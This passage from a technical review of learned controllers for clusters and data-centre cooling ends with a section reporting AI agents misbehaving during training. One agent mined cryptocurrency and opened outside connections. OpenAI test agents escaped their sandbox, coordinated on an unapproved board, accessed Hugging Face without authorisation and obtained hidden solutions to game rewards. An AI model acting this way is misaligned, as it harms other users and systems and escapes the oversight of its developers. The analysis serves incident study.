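The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, but SCOPE adds no margin for uncertainty. On the invented service, this rule would allow nine replicas after the reading at ten, because the predicted latency of 74.5% is below the limit. SCOPE takes small steps and measures often to limit the size and duration of any violation. This approach suits processor settings, which take effect almost at once, but an autoscaler that tried nine replicas and measured a violation would still need five minutes to start the tenth.

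The tests used 12 Spark data-processing programs on a cluster with one master and four workers. Each program ran under five power limits and from ten starting settings.

| Comparator | Its violation rate, as a multiple of SCOPE's | SCOPE's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's built-in power limiter | 54.1 | 9.5 times |
| Bayesian optimisation that ignores the limit | 45.9 | not reported, because of its violations |
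| StageOPT, a safe method with formal guarantees | 11.9 | 1.11 times |
| A model trained beforehand on half of all settings | 3.6 | 1.07 times |

The first row overstates SCOPE's advantage, because some of the tested limits were lower than Intel's limiter could reach with the two frequencies it controls. StageOPT fixes its safe set after a few rounds, so its result reflects this choice as well as its smoothness assumption. Removing only SCOPE's distance limit gave a more informative comparison. The violation rate rose by a factor of only 1.38, so most of SCOPE's advantage probably came from updating its model throughout the run.

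### When the workload changes

Kim and colleagues also measured how quickly a safe set becomes outdated. They tested every setting for a recommendation program, chose settings that never broke the power limit, and applied them to a graph-analysis program, which broke the limit 32 times and took 190 seconds. With its own safe settings, the graph-analysis program finished in 142 seconds without a violation. Even the same program with different data of the same size broke the limit 20 times, mostly within one 20-second period.

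SafeOpt can't respond to this because its safe set never shrinks. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes how, after each trial, the algorithm intersects the new confidence interval for a setting with the old one, so the interval can never widen. This makes sense if the function stays the same and the earlier intervals were right.

Suppose the load on the invented service rises from 800 requests a second to 900. Ten replicas now run at 90% utilisation, and the queue formula gives a latency of 150% of the limit, but ten is still in the safe set. The new reading's interval doesn't overlap the old one, so the intersection is empty and the bounds are no longer valid. A sensible implementation would treat this as an alarm, return to a setting with ample spare capacity and start again.

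Engineers can avoid some of these restarts by adding the load to the model's inputs or by choosing a utilisation target instead of a replica count. Nine replicas at 720 requests a second and ten at 800 both run at 80% utilisation, so a measurement of one helps predict the other. But each extra input means more combinations to search, and Fiedler and colleagues note that SafeOpt is hard to apply with many inputs because it works through a discrete list of settings. SafeOpt is better suited to choosing a few parameters of a conventional rule than to making a new decision every minute.

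### Learning a safe region from cause and effect

Safe optimisation needs a set of safe settings to start from, and a large set is hard to identify from logs. Busy hours bring both more replicas and more late requests, so the settings with the most replicas can look the most dangerous in a raw log. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, address this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Such a graph would show that load affects both the replica count and latency, so the effect of adding a replica has to be estimated by comparing hours with the same load.

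COL is a method for the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio and runs much of its processing on shared servers. It uses a graph of how the network's variables influence one another, with 220 variables and 367 direct influences. COL first observes the network and uses the graph to estimate which settings are safe. It then feeds these estimates into a Gaussian process and expands the safe region through trials, each time choosing the safe setting with the most uncertainty per unit of cost.

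A setting $u$ belongs to the true safe region $S$ if

$$P(\text{requirements met} \mid \text{set } u) \ge \delta,$$

and the method aims for an estimated region $\hat S$ with $P(\hat S \subseteq S) \ge \alpha$. On the testbed the researchers used $\delta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. A "safe" setting could therefore miss the requirements one time in five, and the estimated region could contain unsafe settings with a probability of up to 30%. An operator with an SLO of 99.9% would need much stricter values and many more observations.

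The proof assumes a correct graph, independent observations from a system that doesn't change over time, and a known limit on the same kind of norm that Fiedler and colleagues criticise. It also requires a very large confidence margin. With ten observations, $\alpha = 0.7$ and an information gain of 1, the formula multiplies the standard deviation by about 114, so the estimated probability would need a standard deviation below 0.002 before any setting could qualify as safe. The experiments probably used a smaller margin than the proof requires, because COL's region grew within a few trials.

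In a simulation of servers with a 50-millisecond response limit, Hammar and colleagues counted unsafe trials before each method converged:

| System | COL | CPO (constrained reinforcement learning) | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6.1 | 60,342 | 63,272 |
| Changing over time | 19.8 | 23,412 | 64,293 |

The two reinforcement-learning methods had a harder task because they had to learn a full policy that minimises resource use, while COL only maps which settings are safe. COL's estimated safe region was a quarter as large in the changing system as in the steady one. The results table lists the 80% guarantee for both systems, but the changing system violates the proof's assumptions.

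The testbed ran real 5G software on two servers with simulated radio links. One task was to find safe processor allocations under a constant load, and another was to find a safe threshold for moving phones between neighbouring cells. The paper's headline figure is that COL needs up to ten times fewer samples than a version without the causal starting estimate. That figure comes from the second task, and the estimate made little difference on the first.

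The contrast comes from the data collected before the trials. The researchers recorded the network for 168 hours while they varied its settings, covering the full range of thresholds from 0 to 5 but only processor allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 cores out of a possible 0.3 to 3. Most of the exploration of thresholds therefore took place during that week, and the count excludes any violations that occurred then. To collect similar data on a live network, someone would have to vary the settings as widely or wait for them to vary on their own.

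### Exploring from a cautious policy

SafeOpt and COL evaluate fixed settings, but an autoscaler makes a sequence of decisions, and whether it can safely remove a replica depends on what it can do next. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as one trained in a simulator or on logs. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent act as long as the cautious policy could still take over in time.

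Before each action the algorithm checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted harm so far, $d$ is the limit, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the harm that follows if the agent takes action $a_t$ and the cautious policy makes every decision after that. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. OnSlicing used a similar test, but Wendl and colleagues add a proof and a way to explore.

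Suppose the invented service can afford 2,000 more late requests today, and the agent proposes removing the tenth replica. If the conventional rule took over a minute later, it would order a replacement that needs five minutes to start. Nine replicas would run for six minutes and make about 1,150 requests late. With 500 added for uncertainty, the total is 1,650, so the trial can go ahead. With only 1,500 left in the allowance, it could not. (The example ignores the discount.)

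Between live episodes, the agent trains in a model it has learned from the data so far. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from then on, so avoiding a takeover benefits the agent only if it can earn more itself. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. As that uncertainty shrinks, the safety check permits more actions.

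Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode and the average gap to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. They assume smooth dynamics with known constants, independent noise, and a model whose error bounds contain the truth. They also assume that the cautious policy is safe under every version of the system consistent with the initial data. No autoscaler can meet this last condition at 2,500 requests a second, because even 20 replicas are too few. The limit also applies only to expected harm, so the actual harm in an episode can exceed it.

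SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in five simulated control tasks whose physics differed from the cautious policy's training conditions. It matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five repeated experiments without breaking the limit. These experiments estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the proof's error bounds are only assumed to hold for such networks.

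None of the tests involved computing infrastructure. The car experiment is encouraging because it included delays in both control and measurement, but the car made 60 decisions a second and returned to the start after each attempt. A live cluster cannot be reset this way, and Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single continuous run as an open problem.

### When a reading belongs to the previous setting

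Delayed readings are also a problem for safe optimisation. In the worked example, the agent moved from 11 replicas to ten and measured latency at 75% of the limit. Suppose instead that the monitoring system is a few minutes behind, and the first reading after the change still describes 11 replicas. The agent then records that reading, 55%, as the latency for ten. From this mislabelled reading, it correctly calculates the bound for nine as $70 - 0.9 \times 15 + 34.9 = 91.4$, so it removes another replica, and latency rises to 135% of the limit.

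To prevent this, the system can label each reading with the setting that was active when the requests arrived, and discard readings from just after a change. COL's processor task partly does this by observing the network for five minutes after each trial, in 20 steps of 15 seconds. Longer observation also reduces noise. The invented service receives 48,000 requests a minute, so the slowest 48 determine each minute's 99.9th percentile, and a few requests that happen to be slow can shift it noticeably.

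The proofs rely on noise cancelling out over many measurements, but interference from other tenants can last for hours. If a neighbour's batch job runs only at night, a full afternoon of readings at ten replicas will miss it, even though the confidence interval will be very narrow. An agent therefore needs readings from both busy and quiet periods before it can treat a setting as safe. On a service with a weekly cycle, this takes at least a week for each new setting.

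## What safety costs in performance, and whether learned controllers beat existing ones

An agent that needs a week of readings before it can treat a new setting as safe saves money slowly, because operators may be paying for unneeded replicas in the meantime. Engineers can measure this cost. They also need to know whether the learned controller does better than the rule that already runs the service, because if it doesn't, there is little reason to make it safe.

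### Plotting performance against violations

To find out what a limit costs, an engineer runs the same agent under several limits and plots its performance against its violations. On the invented service at 800 requests a second, nine replicas make 0.4% of requests late and ten make none late. The cheapest policy under a limit on the average therefore mixes the two:

| Limit on late requests | Average replicas needed |
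|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9.00 |
| 0.2% | 9.50 |
| 0.1% (the SLO) | 9.75 |
| 0 | 10.00 |

Tightening the limit from 0.1% to zero requires an extra quarter of a replica, which adds 2.6% to the bill. The multiplier of 12.5 from the earlier example is the slope of this curve when replicas are measured as a share of the cap of 20.

The Kubernetes rule with an 80% target runs ten replicas at this load. If the operators forbid the agent to delay more requests than that rule does, they lose only the quarter of a replica that the agent could have saved under the SLO. The loss is small because the rule is already close to the best policy.

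Allowing for uncertainty can cost much more. The shield in an earlier example kept 11 replicas in case the load rose, or 12 when its readings were five minutes old. While the load stays at 800, the extra replicas prevent no late requests, and they cost four to eight times as much as tightening the limit from 0.1% to zero. Fresher readings would remove the need for the twelfth replica without loosening the limit.

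A curve that covers only the finished policy leaves out the harm done during training. AWARE tested an agent that learned from scratch and violated its SLO about 505 times in its first 400 episodes, while the conventional rules would have violated it about 20 times. Even if the agent never violated it again, the rules would take another 9,700 episodes to reach the same total, or about 22 months at one decision a minute.

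Combining violations, cost and churn into one score also hides differences between controllers. With weights of 0.90 for violations, 0.09 for cost and 0.01 for churn, a controller that holds steady at nine replicas and serves 0.4% of requests late has a penalty of 0.0441 per step. A controller that averages 9.8 replicas on a slightly quieter day and serves no requests late has the same penalty. Reporting the three figures separately would show that only the second controller meets the SLO.

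### Nine predictions about three controllers

The controller that researchers compare a learned one against can matter as much as the metric. In June 2026 Khilji and colleagues re-tested three influential systems: the job schedulers DeepRM and Decima, and the container autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Before running any test with a disturbance, they registered nine predictions, one for each system under each of three disturbances. All nine were that the learned controller would do worse than a conventional one.

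Observation lag makes the controllers act on out-of-date readings, which are ten seconds old for the autoscaler. A heavy-tailed workload contains a few jobs that take far longer than the rest. A misleading input is a small change to what the learned policy observes, chosen to push it towards a wrong decision. But the conventional controller still reads the true state.

For each prediction, the researchers ran 30 paired comparisons in which the learned controller and the strongest conventional controller from each system's released code handled the same workload. They corrected the statistics for testing nine predictions at once. In the table, a positive number means the learned controller did better.

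| Learned controller and measure | Undisturbed | Observation lag | Heavy-tailed workload | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi autoscaler, cost units | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, average completion time in simulator units | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held both concern the Rossi autoscaler, which was already behind before any disturbance.

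The registered test is based on which controller performs better under a disturbance, not on which one's performance drops more. DeepRM's lead fell from 24.5 to 23.6 under the misleading input, but the prediction still counts as failed because DeepRM stayed ahead. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

The misleading input changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states but hardly changed the average slowdown. Khilji and colleagues suspected this was because many of its actions are nearly interchangeable. To test this, they retrained it with three visible jobs to choose from instead of ten. The smaller version was no more vulnerable, and the cause remains unknown.

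### From 965 cost units to 23

The Rossi autoscaler's large lead under lag depends on comparison with a weak baseline, the bare threshold rule, which swings between extremes when its readings are old. Khilji and colleagues replaced that rule with a controller that follows the Kubernetes specification, including the tolerance band and the stabilisation window, and set its utilisation target to 50%.

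| Condition | Rossi autoscaler's lead over the threshold rule | Its lead over the Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Ten-second lag | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Misleading input | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The lead under lag shrinks about 42-fold, and the Kubernetes equivalent wins the other three comparisons. The table also shows that the ranking of the two conventional rules depends on lag. Without lag, the bare threshold rule's cost is 54 units lower than the Kubernetes equivalent's, but with lag it is 942 units higher. A researcher who tested only with fresh readings would therefore choose the rule that performs worse in practice, where readings lag.

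The researchers then tried eight settings of the Kubernetes equivalent, with utilisation targets from 40% to 70% and with or without the stabilisation window. Under lag, the Rossi autoscaler beat three of them, by at most 62 units, and lost to the other five.

The controller also has to keep learning while it runs to perform well. When Khilji and colleagues froze a trained copy, its cost without disturbances was 608.9 units instead of 204.1, and under lag it did worse than the threshold rule by 233.7 units instead of better by 965.1. An operator who stopped the learning to keep the service predictable would get much worse performance than the published results.

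### Decima's missing comparison

Decima's developers reported that it cut average job completion time by 21% compared with tuned heuristics on a 25-node Spark cluster. The code they released includes a simulator but not the cluster set-up. Its conventional schedulers are first in, first out and a fixed division of the machines, and it omits Graphene, one of the strongest rivals in the original simulations. Khilji and colleagues retrained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and found it 3.0% better than the fixed division.

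The 3.0% and 21% figures come from different systems and different baselines, so the first does not refute the second. But nobody can use the released code to check the 21%, which is the figure other researchers cite Decima for.

The researchers also built a more sophisticated scheduler, which favours the job with the least remaining work and respects the dependencies between stages. Decima beat it in all four conditions, by about 140,000 time units without a disturbance and 1.8 million under lag. These results are weaker support for Decima than they look, because under each disturbance its lead over the new scheduler is much larger than its lead over the fixed division, for example 150,000 against 2,001 with the misleading input. If both comparisons used the same workloads, the new scheduler did worse under the disturbances than the fixed division it was meant to improve on.

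Decima's advantage under lag isn't stable either. At a quarter of the registered lag setting, the fixed division won 24 of 30 runs. Under the heavy-tailed workload, Decima won only 16 of 30, and a few very large wins produced its positive average.

### How far the re-test reaches

The simulators model queues, arrivals and the packing of jobs onto machines. They leave out competition for shared hardware, very short bursts of traffic and irregular scheduling delays, all of which affect real clusters. Khilji and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their conclusions, because both controllers in each comparison face the same simplified conditions. That argument is only partly convincing, because the Rossi autoscaler made 27 times as many changes as the threshold rule, and its performance would probably fall more in a simulator where new replicas slowed other work on the same hardware.

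DeepRM's result is also hard to interpret. Part of its lead under lag arose because the rule for outdated decisions often left its opponent idle. With the better rule, the lead falls to about 72, still larger than its undisturbed lead of 24.5. But the researchers did not compare DeepRM with a scheduler that operators use, so even this lead is weak evidence of how it would perform on a production cluster.

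All three systems date from 2016 to 2019, and DeepRM and Decima share two developers. None has an explicit limit on harm, a shield or a fallback policy. The re-test therefore shows that three well-known results are poor evidence for deployment, but it doesn't show how newer, safer controllers would perform against the same comparators.

### Learned control of data-centre cooling

Better evidence from live operation comes from data-centre cooling. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at roughly 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy use. Google's first system only recommended settings, which operators applied by hand. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported 40% lower cooling energy in a live test. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers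 criticised this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Google later let the software control the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works:

1. Every five minutes the software reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions.
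2. It discards actions whose predictions are too uncertain and actions that break the operators' safety constraints.
3. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where a separate local system checks it again before carrying it out.
4. If the software breaks a constraint, the system switches to a neutral state. Operators can also hand control back to the conventional on-site rules at any time.

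Gamble and Gao write that Google chose to keep the software within a narrow operating range even though this reduced savings, but they don't say by how much. By Google's own measurements, energy per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. A comparison with past performance can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the same sites, such as new equipment or different weather.

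Researchers also disagree about whether the algorithm in Google's data centres is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that it is. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, come close to providing one in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe their algorithm as reinforcement learning and as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Their algorithm estimates the long-run energy use of each action from logged data, searches for the best permitted action, and is retrained every day.

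### A controlled test in two buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their agent on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the agent and Trane's conventional rules. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Because Trane had tuned its rules before the test, the agent might save more at an ordinary plant.

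The agent obeyed 59 constraints on its actions, which software could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. To pass one of the 24, an action had to satisfy

$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted reading, $\sigma$ the disagreement among several neural networks, $\alpha$ a caution setting and $u$ the limit. Suppose the water may not exceed 10°C and $\alpha$ is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 9.0°C and an uncertainty of 0.3 passes at 9.6, while one with a better prediction of 8.8°C but an uncertainty of 0.8 fails at 10.4. If the second action would have saved more energy, the plant loses that saving purely for lack of data.

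The data were poor at first because the old rules were deterministic and repeated many of the same actions. Networks trained on these data often ignored the action and predicted energy use from the weather and the load. The researchers had to write tests for this, such as checking how the prediction changed when they raised the target water temperature by half a degree. They came to prefer data that the agent had collected itself, but the agent collected only about 300 examples a day.

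Badly written constraints also caused problems. Some combinations left the agent with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that Trane's own rules broke them too. Luo and colleagues spent considerable time rewriting the constraints with Trane. The agent eventually met its limits on sensor readings about as often as the conventional rules did. Its savings were smaller on hot days with high loads, perhaps because equipment running near its maximum leaves few choices.

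### Cooling results from Meta and a commercial data centre

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. Meta trained its agent in a physics-based simulator because a policy learning online could overheat servers or breach service requirements. The agent then controlled the airflow in one data-centre region, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

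Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on logs from a commercial data centre, without a simulator or live trials. Because the logs covered few settings, their network builds in some of the physics of heat flow. The controller sets the fan speed and valve opening of each of the 11 cooling units in a room.

Its reward is a weighted sum, the same form that caused trouble for the invented autoscaler. The temperature penalty for each sensor is proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the safety threshold. The logarithm is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above it, so the agent loses reward well before a violation. The researchers report no violations in 2,000 hours of live experiments, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare ones. If violations happened independently once every 28 days on average,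 2,000 hours would still pass without one about 5% of the time.

| System | Claimed saving | Basis of the figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommendations | 40% of cooling energy | live test with the system switched on and off | DeepMind |
| Google, direct control | about 30% of energy per unit of cooling | past performance | Google and DeepMind |
| Two commercial buildings | 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | alternate days against tuned rules | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
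| Meta, one region | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | average over the pilot | Meta |
| Commercial data centre | 14–21% of cooling energy | 2,000 hours of live experiments | Zhan and colleagues |

The developers measured every saving in the table themselves. The test with the most careful comparison had the smallest energy savings, but the sites differ too much to rank the results directly.

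Strong safety measures don't seem to have removed the benefit of learned controllers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first imitated an existing policy and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It caused far fewer temperature violations than an agent with penalties in its reward, and still saved substantial power. Cooling is probably an easier setting than job scheduling, because an operator can define most of the goal as energy use within temperature limits, and conventional rules can take over at any time.

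### Google's choice of readable code for scheduling

For scheduling, Google chose a program that engineers can read. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. Google applied it to the formula that Borg uses to rank machines for a waiting job. If $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory, the resulting score is

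$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score is preferred, subject to Borg's other objectives. Suppose a job needs two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with eight cores and 32 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.25$ and scores −2.5. One with four cores and 64 gigabytes free has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.125$ and scores −4.9. The formula favours the first machine, where the job takes equal shares of both resources. On the second, it would leave two cores beside 56 gigabytes, and much of that memory might go unused.

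AlphaEvolve tested candidate formulas in a simulator built from records of Google's clusters, so early failures did not affect live jobs. Engineers checked the best formula on newer records before deploying it across the fleet. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job, which limits the harm from a bad ranking.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the formula had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google says its measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, but no outside group has checked the figure. Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports improvements to caching and database storage but gives no new figure for scheduling.

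Google says it preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. Google did not publish the reinforcement-learning scheduler's scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the performance gap was or whether Google would have chosen the code for its readability alone.

Deployment remains unusual even for systems like AlphaEvolve. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several that score candidate solutions in simulators or similar test programs, and finds reported production use only for AlphaEvolve.

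### Why few learned controllers run clusters

The usual explanation is the technical risk that learned controllers will fail when readings arrive late, workloads change or other tenants interfere, or will cause harm while they learn. The live experiments support the concern about harm during learning. Orange's agent crashed its test network six times, and the agent in the AWARE experiments needed hundreds of episodes to perform as well as ordinary rules. Zhan and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to let an agent learn on a live cooling system, and regard most simulators as too inaccurate to replace one.

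Operators also have to understand what they run. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that they will be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser on a large production system. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) describes a significant gap between reinforcement-learning schedulers and practical deployment. It proposes training a simpler, readable model to reproduce a learned scheduler's decisions, which would give engineers something like Google's formula.

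Machine learning is easier to put into production when it only predicts and a conventional controller acts. Google's Autopilot works this way, and so does the autoscaler at the payment company Alipay, which relies on a learned forecast of each service's request rate. *Multiscale Representation Enhanced Temporal Flow Fusion Model for Long-Term Workload Forecasting* (2024) reports that the forecasts cut the number of running containers from 1,500 to under 500. The developers made this before-and-after comparison themselves, and a service that can run with two-thirds fewer containers may have been badly overprovisioned to begin with.

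Khilji and colleagues offer a different explanation, that researchers have not produced evidence an operator could act on. They argue that journals and conferences reward gains over whatever baseline is convenient, and that few studies compare a learned controller with one that operators use. They point to similar problems in other research, where most published neural methods for recommender systems failed to beat properly tuned older ones, and simple linear policies have matched deep networks on standard reinforcement-learning tests.

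Their re-test strongly supports the claim that the evidence is weak. It supports their explanation for this much less, because they tested only three systems and didn't study how reviewers judge papers or how operators choose controllers. It also does not refute much of the technical-risk explanation. DeepRM and Decima trained in simulators, so their results don't include the harm that the same training would do on a live cluster.

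Weak published evidence can't explain Google's decision, since the company had its own simulator, records and comparison. Weak evidence probably matters more to smaller operators, who depend on published results. They would also gain less from a successful controller, since an improvement of 0.7% frees a large amount of capacity at Google but only about seven machines on a cluster of 1,000.

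## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning on shared clusters

Learned controllers seldom run production clusters, but language-model agents already work on shared clusters because developers train and test them there. A developer may run thousands of these agents at once, each typing commands in its own isolated environment (a sandbox) while a grader scores the results. Developers reported one case in December 2025 and another in August 2026 in which such agents did things on a shared cluster that nobody had asked for.

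### One score for a whole task

A typical training task for a coding agent consists of a description, a sandbox and a set of tests. The agent works for many turns, and then the grader runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has to repair the script that starts new replicas of the invented service. In one run it edits a single file, and the tests pass. In another it makes the same edit but also leaves a program running that slows a neighbour's job. Both runs earn a reward of 1 because the reward function has no term for slowing other jobs.

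The simplest training method for such agents is called REINFORCE. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper behind the first of the two cases, used it as a starting point. Its update follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\,]$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. A pass therefore makes every action in the run more likely, including the useless ones. Over many runs this partly cancels out. If the agent takes some optional action in a share $q$ of its runs, the average push on that action's logit is

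$$q(1-q)\,\bigl(\text{pass rate with the action} - \text{pass rate without it}\bigr).$$

If a stray program doesn't affect the test results, training on average neither encourages nor discourages running it, and the agent may come to run it more or less often by chance. If searching the cluster for leaked answers raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, training encourages the search, and the agent will search more often. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore reinforce harmful actions that help the agent pass the tests and don't discourage those that don't affect the results.

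The masks and shields described earlier are hard to apply to language-model agents because engineers can't list in advance every shell command an agent might run. A side-effect penalty would need an estimate of how each command affects every other job on the cluster.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces ROME, an open-source agent trained on more than a million trajectories. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, although the training curves had shown no sign of a problem. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

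The agent had used graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside address. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the firewall violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

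The paper describes these behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. This plausibly explains the outside connection, which an agent could use to fetch a published solution. It is less convincing for the mining, which doesn't help the agent pass tests. By the formula above, the reward would neither encourage nor discourage mining on average. The agent may have learned to mine by chance or from text in its earlier training data, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

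The case reached a wider public in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. According to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the researchers ruled out prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. The published evidence, which consists of matching timestamps and logs and the statement that no task prompt requested mining, is not enough to rule this out. The team built its tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from developer forums. Any of these could have contained a hidden instruction or a package that mines when installed, and the logs would still have shown the agent starting the process.

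The paper's account of the incident omits the number of episodes, the GPU time used, the tasks involved and any transcript. It is also unclear which model was acting, because the account starts with generating training data, for which the team used several models, and only later refers to reinforcement learning. The account also omits the reward those episodes earned, which would be the most useful figure. If those episodes passed no more often than others, the reward probably did not teach the agent to mine.

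In response, the team created training data covering three areas: safety and security, staying within set boundaries, and honest, traceable behaviour. An automated system planted hazards in the prompts, code repositories and tool descriptions of ordinary tasks, for example to steer an agent towards changing protected system files during a code edit. The team then generated trajectories in which the model completed these tasks safely, and used them in later training. The paper doesn't give violation rates before and after, so it doesn't show whether the data worked. It also doesn't explain why the sandboxes' own network limits, which it describes elsewhere, failed to stop the traffic.

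### Unsolved tasks in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills went outside their test environment and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the incident partly to the tasks and rewards.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. During the incident, the agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it were from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

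This is to be expected under a pass-or-fail score. An agent that gives up is certain to score zero, so anything with even a small chance of passing has a higher expected score. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. However, the figures don't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of time spent on it. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often, and an agent stuck on an unsolved task keeps working for longer. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable but very hard.

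OpenAI found related behaviour in earlier training. One agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent went outside its intended tools, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing had become more common over one of the training runs for the model that drove the incident. The reward probably contributed to the rise, since probing helped agents pass. But OpenAI does not report a comparison run without rewards for probing, and the agents' growing skill could explain some of the rise.

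Some impossible tasks were unintentional. In May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but its sandbox blocked internet access. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make such faults hard to eliminate.

The agents also overloaded a shared internal server that was meant to supply software packages. It became unavailable late on July 4, several days before they accessed Hugging Face. As with the evictions on Google's clusters, this load did not affect the agents' scores.

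### A different account of the motive

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They agree with OpenAI that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

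OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would help against theft but do little about agents trying to get an impossible task past the scorer.

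Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if agents pursue only their own scores. Agents with impossible tasks had little to lose, which may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI also suggests that its models learned to collaborate during training with an official messaging tool and carried the habit over.

The outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and mostly studied the period from July 7 to 13. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, so only OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that training reinforced probing.

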